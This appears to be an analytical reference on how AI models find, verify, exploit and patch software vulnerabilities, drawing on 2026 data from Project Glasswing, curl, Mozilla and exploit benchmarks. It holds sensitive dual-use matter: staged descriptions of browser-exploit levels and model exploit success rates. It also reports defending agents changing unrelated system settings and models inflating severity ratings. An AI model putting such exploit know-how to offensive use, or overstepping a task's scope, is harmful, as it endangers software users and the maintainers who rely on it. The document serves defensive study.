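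Researchers can also use collisions to estimate how many flaws there are. Geer borrowed the method from biologists, who catch, mark and release some frogs from a pond, then count the marked ones in a second catch. If the first catch is *n*₁ frogs and the second is *n*₂, of which *m* are marked, the pond holds about *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* frogs. Catches of 41 and 62, with six marked frogs in the second, give an estimate of about 424, or 377 with a correction for small samples.

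Capture-recapture estimates the number of flaws in a program from the overlap between two searches. If one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 10 = 200. Together the teams have found 80, so about 120 are left. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Two teams that use the same model can badly violate the second assumption. If the program has 200 flaws but the teams find 36 of the same ones, the estimated total falls to about 56. They have already found 54, so they would conclude that about two are left when there are 146.

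A high collision rate can therefore mean that there are few flaws or that the searchers are alike, and only the first is evidence that the supply is running out.

### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. They measured an attacker's success by the number of zero-days it holds, meaning flaws that it has found and the defender hasn't. A program has *N* flaws. *A* is the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, in units that each produce one expected discovery. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

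min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

In a program with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker holds 0.9 zero-days on average, because there is a one in ten chance that both found the same flaw. When each side finds five, the attacker holds 2.5. At eight each the number falls to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. If the defender puts in at least as much effort as the attacker, growth on both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

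Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in land war. An army too small to cover its border leaves gaps where the attacker can concentrate. France's Maginot Line covered only part of the eastern border, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have extended the line and fared better. The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can launch enough interceptors to cover the air around it, so they expect growth in both sides' resources to keep favoring the attacker in that case.

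For simplicity, their model of software assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes such as diminishing returns. The model also treats a flaw as useless to the attacker once the defender has found it, although in practice someone still has to write and install a patch.

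The defender must also respond to the attacker's growing effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses that many companies don't. In the ten-flaw program, if the defender's effort stays at one while the attacker's rises from one to five, the attacker's zero-days increase from 0.9 to 4.5, and they would keep increasing with more effort by the attacker.

### A million bugs

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives an example of how far away the turning point could be. In it, a large product has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. The defender works for an army, has the source code and dozens of experts, and benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

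With a million bugs, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours. In a year, the attacker finds one and the defender finds 10,000, or 1% of the total. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't follow from its own inputs and overstates how many bugs the defender finds. With the correct figure, there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug, despite putting in 10,000 times as much effort.

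Anderson concluded that attack is simply easier than defense, but the example holds effort constant at a low level. The following calculation, which is this reference's own and not Anderson's, shows what happens if shared automation multiplies both sides' effort by the same factor, *k*.

The attacker finds about *k* flaws. The chance that the defender has missed a given one is e^(−0.01*k*), so the attacker holds about *k* × e^(−0.01*k*) flaws that the defender doesn't know about. The last column of the table assumes, more realistically, that a flaw the defender finds gets fixed on a given target only 90% of the time. The attacker can then use *k* × (0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−0.01*k*)) flaws against that target.

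| Effort on both sides (*k*) | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender has missed | Usable on a target with 90% of the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 43 |
| 500 | 500 | 3.4 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 100 |

The third column follows Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. It peaks at *k* = 100, when the defender has found 63% of the bugs, and then collapses. The last column does not collapse. The number of flaws the attacker can use hardly changes between *k* = 100 and *k* = 300, then rises again, because the attacker keeps finding flaws that the defender already knows about but this target hasn't fixed. To leave the attacker with less than one usable flaw at *k* = 1,000, the target would need more than 99.9% of the fixes.

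A defender who finds nearly every flaw gains the advantage of exhausting the supply only if almost all the flaws are also repaired and the repairs installed. Repair and installation may not speed up in proportion to the search. Anderson joked that even the defender's original stream of reports would lead Microsoft to block the sender, and at *k* = 1,000 someone would have to repair nearly a million bugs.

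Anderson considered three possible ways around this problem. First, perhaps only 1% of bugs matter for security. Every number in the table would then shrink by a factor of 100, and the attacker would need 100 volunteers to find one useful flaw a year. This was more reassuring in 2001 than it is now, because a model can do the volunteers' work. Second, a single change might remove many bugs at once. If half the security-critical bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a reserved area of memory, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Third, developers might make the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find every bug in it, or even prove that it has none.

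The second and third approaches look more promising than searching harder for one bug at a time, because both reduce the number of flaws without the defender having to find each one. Anderson doubted that software makers would adopt the third, since a small secure core makes it harder for others to write applications, which makes the product less attractive.

### New code and new models refill the supply

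Neither model adds flaws during the search, but real software changes all the time. In *Curves of Error*, Geer (2019) multiplied 100 billion lines of new code a year by 40 flaws per thousand lines to get a rough estimate of 4 billion new flaws a year. That figure includes mistakes of every kind, but if 1% matter for security, the proportion Anderson suggested, that is still 40 million a year.

Patches can add flaws too. One of Ozment's models of OpenBSD estimated 0.15 new flaws per fix. At that rate, clearing 100 flaws takes about 118 fixes, since the first 100 create 15 more, repairing those creates two or three more, and so on. The extra fixes slow the defender down, but the supply would be endless only if each fix added at least one new flaw on average.

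New features are the bigger problem because they bring new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition for a lasting defensive advantage is that defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, faster than new ones arrive. A software maker that searches every change for flaws before release could meet this condition. A company that last updated its software in 2019 has added no new flaws since then, but it hasn't removed the old ones either.

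Searches aren't random, either. Ozment noted that when researchers discover a new class of mistake, they all look for examples of it and quickly find the obvious ones. Rescorla mentioned flaws in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, that came from the original code and had survived its developers' audits. The balance between offense and defense therefore depends on how many flaws current methods can find, and that number can jump when the methods improve.

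A better model can undo a defender's progress. Suppose both sides have found all ten of the flaws in a program that the current model can detect, and the maintainer has fixed them, leaving the attacker with no zero-days. A stronger model then arrives that can detect 30 more, and each side quickly finds ten of these. On average, the attacker now holds 6.7 zero-days. If the defender goes on to find and fix all 30, the number returns to zero until the next model. The supply can run out repeatedly, and how often attackers benefit depends on whether defenders finish each search before models improve again.

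### When both sides use the same model

Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that highly optimized search tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, which would favor the defender. The idea is older than their paper. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange with Rescorla, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that people experienced in a field tend to think alike. Ozment listed similar tools among the reasons for rediscovery.

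Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which the defender finds 20 and the attacker finds 10. If the searches are independent, they have two flaws in common on average, and the attacker holds eight that the defender missed. If both use the same model and have nine in common, the attacker holds only one that the defender missed. Each repair is also more likely to remove a flaw that the attacker has, with the chance rising from one in ten to nearly one in two.

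The same overlap makes delay more dangerous. While the defender's 20 reported flaws are waiting for repair, the attacker can use two of them in the first case and nine in the second. The overlap also changes Rescorla's calculation by raising the chance that an attacker has the defender's flaw from 10% to 45%. That is enough to justify disclosure where fast installation has lowered the threshold to one third, but not where the threshold is 80%. A shared model therefore strengthens the case for finding and publishing flaws, provided that repairs follow quickly.

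Some evidence suggests that overlap grew in 2026, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the possible flaws its models have found. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the software flaw-tracking company VulnCheck, counted two entries marked as duplicates on September 8 and 1,670 on November 2, or 4.4% of all 37,966 findings. VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

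That may be part of the explanation. But VulnCheck doesn't define "duplicate", and the word could also cover two of Anthropic's own findings that describe the same mistake. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the increase from two to 1,670 in eight weeks may partly reflect when someone checked the entries. The 4.4% isn't comparable with the 12.7% from Herr and colleagues, because its denominator includes thousands of findings that nobody outside Anthropic has seen, and any of these might later turn out to be duplicates.

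Individual cases are better evidence that collisions happen. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found several entries whose patches seem to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaws. In another case, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Garrity expected other researchers with AI tools to find many of the flaws still in Anthropic's backlog, and worried that attackers would find some of them first.

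All of these are collisions between defenders. They show that defenders increasingly find the same flaws, but not how often an attacker had found them too, since attackers don't file reports. They also can't show whether the supply is running out, because a shared model would produce duplicates even in a program full of flaws. Geer suggested having three or more independent teams test the same program. If the teams used models from different developers, and some human experts used none, such a test could help show whether duplicates come from a shared model or a shrinking supply. If the teams mostly found the same flaws, the program would probably have few left. If only the teams with the same model agreed, the model would be a more likely cause of the overlap than a shortage of flaws.

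## Finding flaws and confirming that they are real

A search brings a defender closer to finding every flaw only if someone can tell which results are real. During 2026, checking became the slow part of the work because models produced candidate findings much faster than people, many of them volunteers, could check them.

### From suspicion to report

Older automatic tools mostly look for known patterns of bad code, or feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see if it crashes. A language model can also read the code. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that follows data from one part of a program to another and works out how the parts interact. For each flaw, the tool reports the likely impact, the severity, the steps to reproduce it, and the model's confidence that it is real.

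In the file-receiving server described at the start, a model might trace the message length, which the sender supplies, to where the program uses it and find no check along the way. This suggests a flaw but doesn't confirm it. To test it, the model can run a private copy of the program, send a false length and see whether memory is corrupted. If nothing happens, the model can revise the hypothesis or drop it. Automatic tests like this remove many of the model's mistakes before a person has to read about them.

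*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. The model reported its first memory flaw after twenty minutes. One Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate machine, two more checked it, and the team sent Mozilla a report with a proposed patch. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked for all the findings in bulk, including crashes nobody had checked. The team eventually covered nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports, which yielded 22 security flaws, 14 of them severe. Many of the remaining reports could still describe real bugs, because a program can crash without giving an attacker anything useful.

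Mozilla's staff said three things made them trust the reports: a minimal input that triggers the fault, a detailed demonstration, and a candidate patch.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It thought its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release publicly without stronger safeguards, so it first gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

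Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In the open-source projects, the model had rated 6,202 of its candidate findings high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed severe flaws.

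Anthropic (2026) also published a dashboard for the open-source work, covering findings of every severity. The table compares the dashboard's May figures with those Anthropic (2026) gave for November 2.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Share surviving in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
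| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects and included 3,225 that had not gone through the review, so they are not a subset of the 6,009 valid findings. Maintainers had patched 1.7% of the candidates.

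Review is the bottleneck. Between the two dates, the outside firms reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the models produced about 91. By November, about 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported. At the same pace, the firms would need nearly three years to review them, even if the models stopped searching.

After review, reporting and repair add further delays. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them, although some of the 6,009 may not need a report because the maintainer already knows about them. The share of reported findings that maintainers had patched rose from 6.1% in May to 12.4% in November. Many of the reports were still recent in both months, so neither percentage is a final success rate.

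### What the 94.2% and the 217 measure

The validity rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, not the other 31,590. Anthropic gives the firms the most severe findings first. Based on the November counts alone, the number of valid findings could be anywhere from 6,009 to 37,599.

"Valid" is also a broad category that, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. The page defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another Anthropic finding, so the rise in duplicates is not evidence that outsiders were finding the same flaws.

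VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes in November and called the result a staggering failure. Anthropic's count is 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced both numbers to Anthropic's records. VulnCheck counted the ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counted every reported finding for which the maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied. The ledger hides most details until the disclosure period ends, and Anthropic updates it in batches, which may explain why the other 412 findings lack that status.

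The better number for judging repair is 629. VulnCheck's broader complaint holds after the correction, since maintainers had still not patched seven out of eight reported findings.

### Organizations that repair their own code

Repair went much faster when the organization searching for flaws also controlled the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, but these figures don't show how many it had repaired. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

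Companies also used Claude Security, with a model that was already publicly available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. From May to November, maintainers patched about three a day of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic says most of the difference is because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

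All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool. They also don't include how many companies shared the 2,100 repairs or how serious the flaws were, so the ratio of 100 to three overstates what any one company gained. The explanation is still plausible, because a company's own engineers know which inputs an outsider can control, can ask the colleague who wrote the code, and don't have to persuade a stranger that a report deserves attention.

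Paid staff can give an open-source project much the same advantage. The company behind the encryption library wolfSSL says it fixes reported flaws in 36 hours on average. Mythos Preview's search of the library's code led to eight CVE records, which are entries in the standard public catalog of flaws.

### Why better reports made more work for curl

The data-transfer program curl has an estimated 30 billion installations and a small core team. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has described the effect of AI reports in unusual detail.

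At first, reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened, and curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February 2026. By the spring, these false reports had nearly disappeared. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the reports that replaced them are typically accurate, so the project can't ignore them without leaving its users exposed. Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), put the time to assess one report at hours to days. Better reports take longer to assess, but once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

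So the model's improved accuracy gave the maintainers more work. They could quickly reject an invented crash, but when a real crash required an unusual combination of settings, someone had to work out whether any application used those settings and whether an outsider could cause the crash on purpose.

Even findings labeled "confirmed" had to be checked. Anthropic's model reported five flaws in curl, but Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, announced in May that it had found one. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists the other four as three false alarms and an ordinary bug.

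By October every key maintainer was overloaded, so from October 26 curl required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and kept only the more serious ones private. More than 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity, so most reports would lose the private period that coordinated disclosure is meant to provide. Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help assess reports and write patches, and accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to use the publicly reported flaws.

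### Sending reports that nobody has reviewed

On October 8, Anthropic responded to its backlog of unreviewed findings with OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and had reviewed about 6,000. Projects that opt in now receive reports without human review. Cornelißen notes in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that other AI agents check each finding before it is sent.

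Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that Anthropic had professional testers assess 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. Of these, 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was invalid. At least for the most severe findings, human reviewers seem to find few false alarms. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who said that a report with a working exploit leaves an engineer little to do because they can check it immediately.

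The low and medium findings look different. On November 5, curl received 45 reports from the scanner, 44 rated low and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flaw, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report had the matter backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw that it warned about.

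This batch was 91% accurate if all real problems count, but 11% accurate if only flaws that curl recognizes count. Curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity flaw, so the second figure would have been somewhat higher a year earlier. The pattern was similar at wolfSSL, where 72 of 74 reports were valid and five became CVE records. The scanner can also find serious flaws. Cornelißen quotes Stenberg's judgment that one of its findings was among the worst in curl for years.

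The 41 real problems still needed repair. Some proposed patches were almost right, but more often a person had to read a very long report and write the fix. Eleven problems remained open after two weeks.

Anthropic's models also tend to overstate severity. Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The true gap may be wider, because maintainers' ratings usually come from published security notices, which dismissed findings wouldn't normally get.

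Maintainers can't use inflated severity ratings to deal with a backlog in the easiest way, which is to handle the worst reports first. If 92 of 100 reports are marked urgent, the ratings identify only eight that can wait. Projects that join OSS Scanner can specify which inputs might come from an attacker and how to rate severity. This should help, since the model can read the code but may lack information about how people use it.

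Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified severe reports. Cornelißen objects that it therefore helps those who need it least, while a library that two people maintain in the evenings still has to wait for Anthropic's reviewers. An unreviewed report also has no deadline unless Anthropic later confirms it. That is fair to the maintainer, but a report of a real flaw can sit in an inbox indefinitely without anyone following up.

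Money could relieve part of the shortage. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

### The work that attackers can skip

Attackers need to confirm only the flaws they intend to use. They don't write reports, argue about severity, or care whether someone else has already told the maintainer.

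Suppose a model produces 100 candidate flaws for one program, ten of which would be useful in an attack, and checking each takes four hours. A criminal who tries them in random order will, on average, find the first useful one after about nine checks, or 37 hours. The maintainer has to check all 100, which takes 400 hours, and then fix the real flaws.

How much checking the criminal avoids depends on how common useful flaws are. If only one of the 100 is useful, the criminal needs about 50 checks on average and saves only half the work. If none is, the criminal does as much checking as the maintainer and gains nothing. An attacker who checked curl's 45 reports might well have found nothing useful. Attackers therefore avoid most of the slowdown in neglected software with many serious flaws, but much less of it in software that others have already searched hard.

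Automatic checking saves defenders more hours than attackers because defenders have more to check. If a check takes 24 minutes instead of four hours, the maintainer saves 360 hours and the criminal saves 33. But the criminal still finishes first and can automate nearly all of the checking, since a successful attack on a private copy of the program proves the flaw is real. A maintainer also has to decide whether the flaw matters to users. The criminal has one extra task, turning the flaw into a dependable exploit, which can be harder than finding it.

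Little of this has appeared in attack records so far. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of the flaws. That weakens the idea that attackers can readily use every reported flaw. But the count leaves out flaws that only attackers know about, because those have no CVE records.

### How much the stronger model added

The number of severe flaws on record jumped when Mythos Preview arrived. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the CVE records of 21 major organizations. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws exceeded its 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But the organizations were also spending far more on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI therefore considered it unclear how much the model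 helped find flaws in practice. It saw a clearer gain in checking them, because Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and rated severity more accurately than earlier models, although its ratings still needed correction.

If that is right, the stronger model helps most at the stage where defenders are slowest. Attackers have fewer candidates to check, so they gain less from a drop in false alarms.

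Epoch AI also took curl as a sign that other AI tools had already found nearly everything that Mythos Preview could. Stenberg had seen no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than its predecessors. He may be right about the model, but curl still had many flaws. Researchers went looking for them after his May announcement, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18, a record for curl. Four were of medium severity and the rest were low.

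The same thing happened again in August. Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. The security company AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Six became CVE records, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE was advertising its product, but curl's maintainers accepted the flaws as real. An empty result from the strongest model means only that one tool, used in one way, has stopped finding flaws. The instructions and software around a model can apparently matter as much as the model itself.

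Attackers may be able to do the same with open-weight models, but this is less certain. Epoch AI cites AISLE's claim that even some small open models recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This suggests that attackers could find some such flaws even though Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private. But recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it, because a recognition test may not count false alarms elsewhere in the program.

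Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a flaw. A small model flags all ten, but also flags 5% of the sound functions. It would score perfectly on a test of only the ten flawed functions, but on the full program it would flag about 510 functions, 98% of them wrongly. A volunteer maintainer could hardly use such a list. An attacker who can test each flagged function automatically might, so a weak model can be more useful to an attacker than to the maintainer.

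### What a count of candidates can't measure

Finding a flaw privately doesn't make a program more or less secure, because the flaw was already there and remains until someone repairs it. The danger increases if the report leaks or an attacker finds the same flaw before it is repaired, and decreases when users get the patch. Glasswing's 37,966 candidates therefore shouldn't be counted as security gained, nor the 37,337 without a patch as new openings for attackers. Many of the candidates may be ordinary bugs, and attackers may never find some of the real flaws.

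The count also doesn't reflect how serious each finding is. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. That flaw adds one to the total, as would a crash that occurs only with settings nobody uses.

A better way to compare two search tools is to count the serious flaws maintainers repaired because of each and the hours they spent checking candidates. Suppose one tool produces 1,000 candidates that lead to 20 serious repairs, and another produces 100 that lead to 30. If each candidate takes four hours to check, maintainers spend 200 hours checking per serious repair with the first tool and about 13 with the second.

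## Comparing the same model at attack and at repair

Once someone has confirmed a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit and the maintainer needs a patch, and the same model can work on either. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The company says general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. The published scores are a poor guide to which job the model does better, partly because a patch is much harder to check than an exploit.

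### Why a patch is harder to check

A tester can check whether an exploit works by hiding a random secret where only an intruder could read it and seeing whether the agent returns it. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 898 known flaws in widely used software. In a separate test, Anthropic counted an exploit only if it read the secret on the vulnerable version of a program and failed on the patched version, which shows that the exploit depends on the patched flaw.

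One success proves that an attack is possible, but not that it is reliable. Reliability matters to an attacker who expects only one chance. For one flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote one that works nearly every time.

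A patch has to stop the attack, fix the underlying flaw and leave everything else working, but rerunning the exploit tests only whether the patch stops that attack.

In the earlier example of the file-receiving server, a researcher's test message has a stated length of 100 bytes but contains 5,000, so the program writes 4,900 bytes past the end of the reserved memory and crashes. Patch A rejects any message over 4,096 bytes, while Patch B rejects any message whose actual length differs from the stated one.

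| Message | Original program | With Patch A | With Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 100 bytes, contains 5,000 (the researcher's test) | Overwrites memory | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| States 100, contains 1,000 | Overwrites memory | Overwrites memory | Refuses it |
| States 10,000, contains 10,000 | Accepts it | Refuses it | Accepts it |
| States 100, contains 104, from a customer's old software that miscounts | Overwrites four bytes, usually without visible harm | Same as the original | Refuses it |

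Patch A passes the test that exposed the flaw, but an attacker can get around it by sending a shorter message. It also stops customers from sending large files. Patch B removes the flaw, but it cuts off customers whose old software miscounts by a few bytes. Testing for the flaw can't settle whether to release Patch B now or give those customers time to update, so someone has to decide.

More tests would expose the flaw in Patch A. But tests can cover only some of the possible messages, and only a proof covers them all. If a model writes both the patch and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

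### Agents that attack and defend at once

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for security testers. The results came out in October 2025, but the platform had ended these contests in June, and every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from that May. The scores are therefore dated, but the design is still useful because both sides had the same model, the same kind of machine and the same amount of time.

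In each match, two teams with identical vulnerable Linux machines competed for 15 minutes. One agent on each team defended the team's machine with full administrator access. The other attacked the opponent's machine, starting with only its network address. A team could earn 300 points for stealing two secret files and 200 for keeping its own services running.

| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
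|---|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defense looks nearly twice as successful as attack when any patch counts as a success, a statistically significant difference, but the difference disappears when services must also stay fully available. Balassone and colleagues found that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost availability points as a result.

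The published match records allow a rough check on this explanation. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 11 (44%) kept full availability, compared with 14 of the 21 (67%) that patched nothing. Some teams probably did lose points because of patching or the meddling that came with it. But a third of the teams that patched nothing did too, so bad patches can't explain all the lost points.

The same records raise doubts about how much protection the patches gave. Opponents got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders patched a flaw (32%) and 5 of the 21 whose defenders didn't (24%). This doesn't mean that patching made things worse, since some machines probably had flaws that were easy for both sides to find, and some intruders may have arrived before the patch. A team also got credit for patching one flaw, though its machine may have had several.

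Balassone and colleagues call the stricter comparison near-parity and present it as evidence against an inherent attacker's advantage. It is fair evidence against that advantage in this setting, but 46 teams are too few to establish near-parity. Defense succeeded 11 times and attack 13, which is compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defense to a 22-point lead for attack. Under the strictest measure, the defender also gets credit when the attacking agent was too weak to get in, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

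The recorded cost of all the matches was $194, or about $4 per team per match. Each team's bill covered both of its agents, so it doesn't show whether attack or defense was cheaper.

### Tests of repair

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes BountyBench, which uses 40 web-application flaws from bug bounty programs and gives agents separate pass-or-fail tasks in finding, exploiting and patching. An agent can therefore have three scores on the same set of flaws, but the scores rest on different checks. An agent passes at exploiting if its attack works, and at patching if the grader's tests find nothing wrong.

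DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in real programs so they could grade the results. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws.

Planted flaws can make repair look easier than it usually is. Whoever plants a flaw already has the correct code, so the fix may be to restore a line or two. A real flaw can come from a design that many other parts of the program now depend on, which can make it harder to fix. Because the grader knows that every planted flaw is real, the test also leaves out the work of checking whether reports are valid, which curl's maintainers spent much of 2026 doing.

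Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, tests whether an agent can fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passed 59.8% of the functional tests but only 19.0% of the security tests. In at least 40% of the tasks, the program worked but failed the security test. A maintainer who ran only the functional tests would have accepted those changes. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that models need help with security, and a single score from one company is weak evidence. Still, it is a reason not to assume that models have improved as much at repair as at attack, where progress is much better documented.

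### Exploit writing in 2026

Earlier attack tests often counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley divided an attack into 16 steps on five levels and tested models on 41 flaws in the browser engine V8, with its usual protections switched on. One of those protections is a sandbox, which walls off the memory that a web page's code can use.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Steps |
|---|---|---|
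| Reach | Run the faulty code | 2 |
| Trigger | Make the vulnerable version fail where the patched one doesn't | 3 |
| Control inside the sandbox | Read and change memory within the walled-off area | 4 |
| Control outside the sandbox | Read and change memory anywhere in the program | 5 |
| Takeover | Redirect the program and make it run the attacker's instructions | 2 |

A program checks every step. It repeats the higher steps with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on a memorized address fails. The agents receive the patch, so this tests their ability to exploit n-days.

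In May 2026, the eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often cause a crash. Only GPT-5.5 took control of the engine, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, took full control for 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report 21 when they include runs in which the test software prompted the model to use its remaining time.

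The percentages companies publish for this test are easy to misread. The Decoder gave Mythos Preview's score as 69%, although 18 of 41 is 44%. The published score appears to be the average share of the 16 steps completed. An agent that finished the first three levels on every flaw but never escaped the sandbox would score 9 out of 16, or 56%.

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, with flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Agents receive an input that triggers the flaw, but they don't receive the patch, and they have two hours to build an exploit. Wang and colleagues ran the main test with standard defenses switched off, then switched them on and retested each model only on the tasks it had solved. One common defense puts a program's code and data at random addresses, so an attacker can't predict where they are.

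| Model | Flaws exploited without the defenses | Of those, exploited again with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |

These defenses work without anyone finding or patching the particular flaw. They stopped the weaker models almost completely and the strongest model about 70% of the time. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per task and might have failed some tasks on a second try even without the defenses.

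An attempt with GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 on average, so trying all 898 flaws cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each of the 120 working exploits. These programs ran without their standard defenses, and exploits against protected programs would cost much more. Harder targets also take longer to exploit. In runs of up to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits after two hours.

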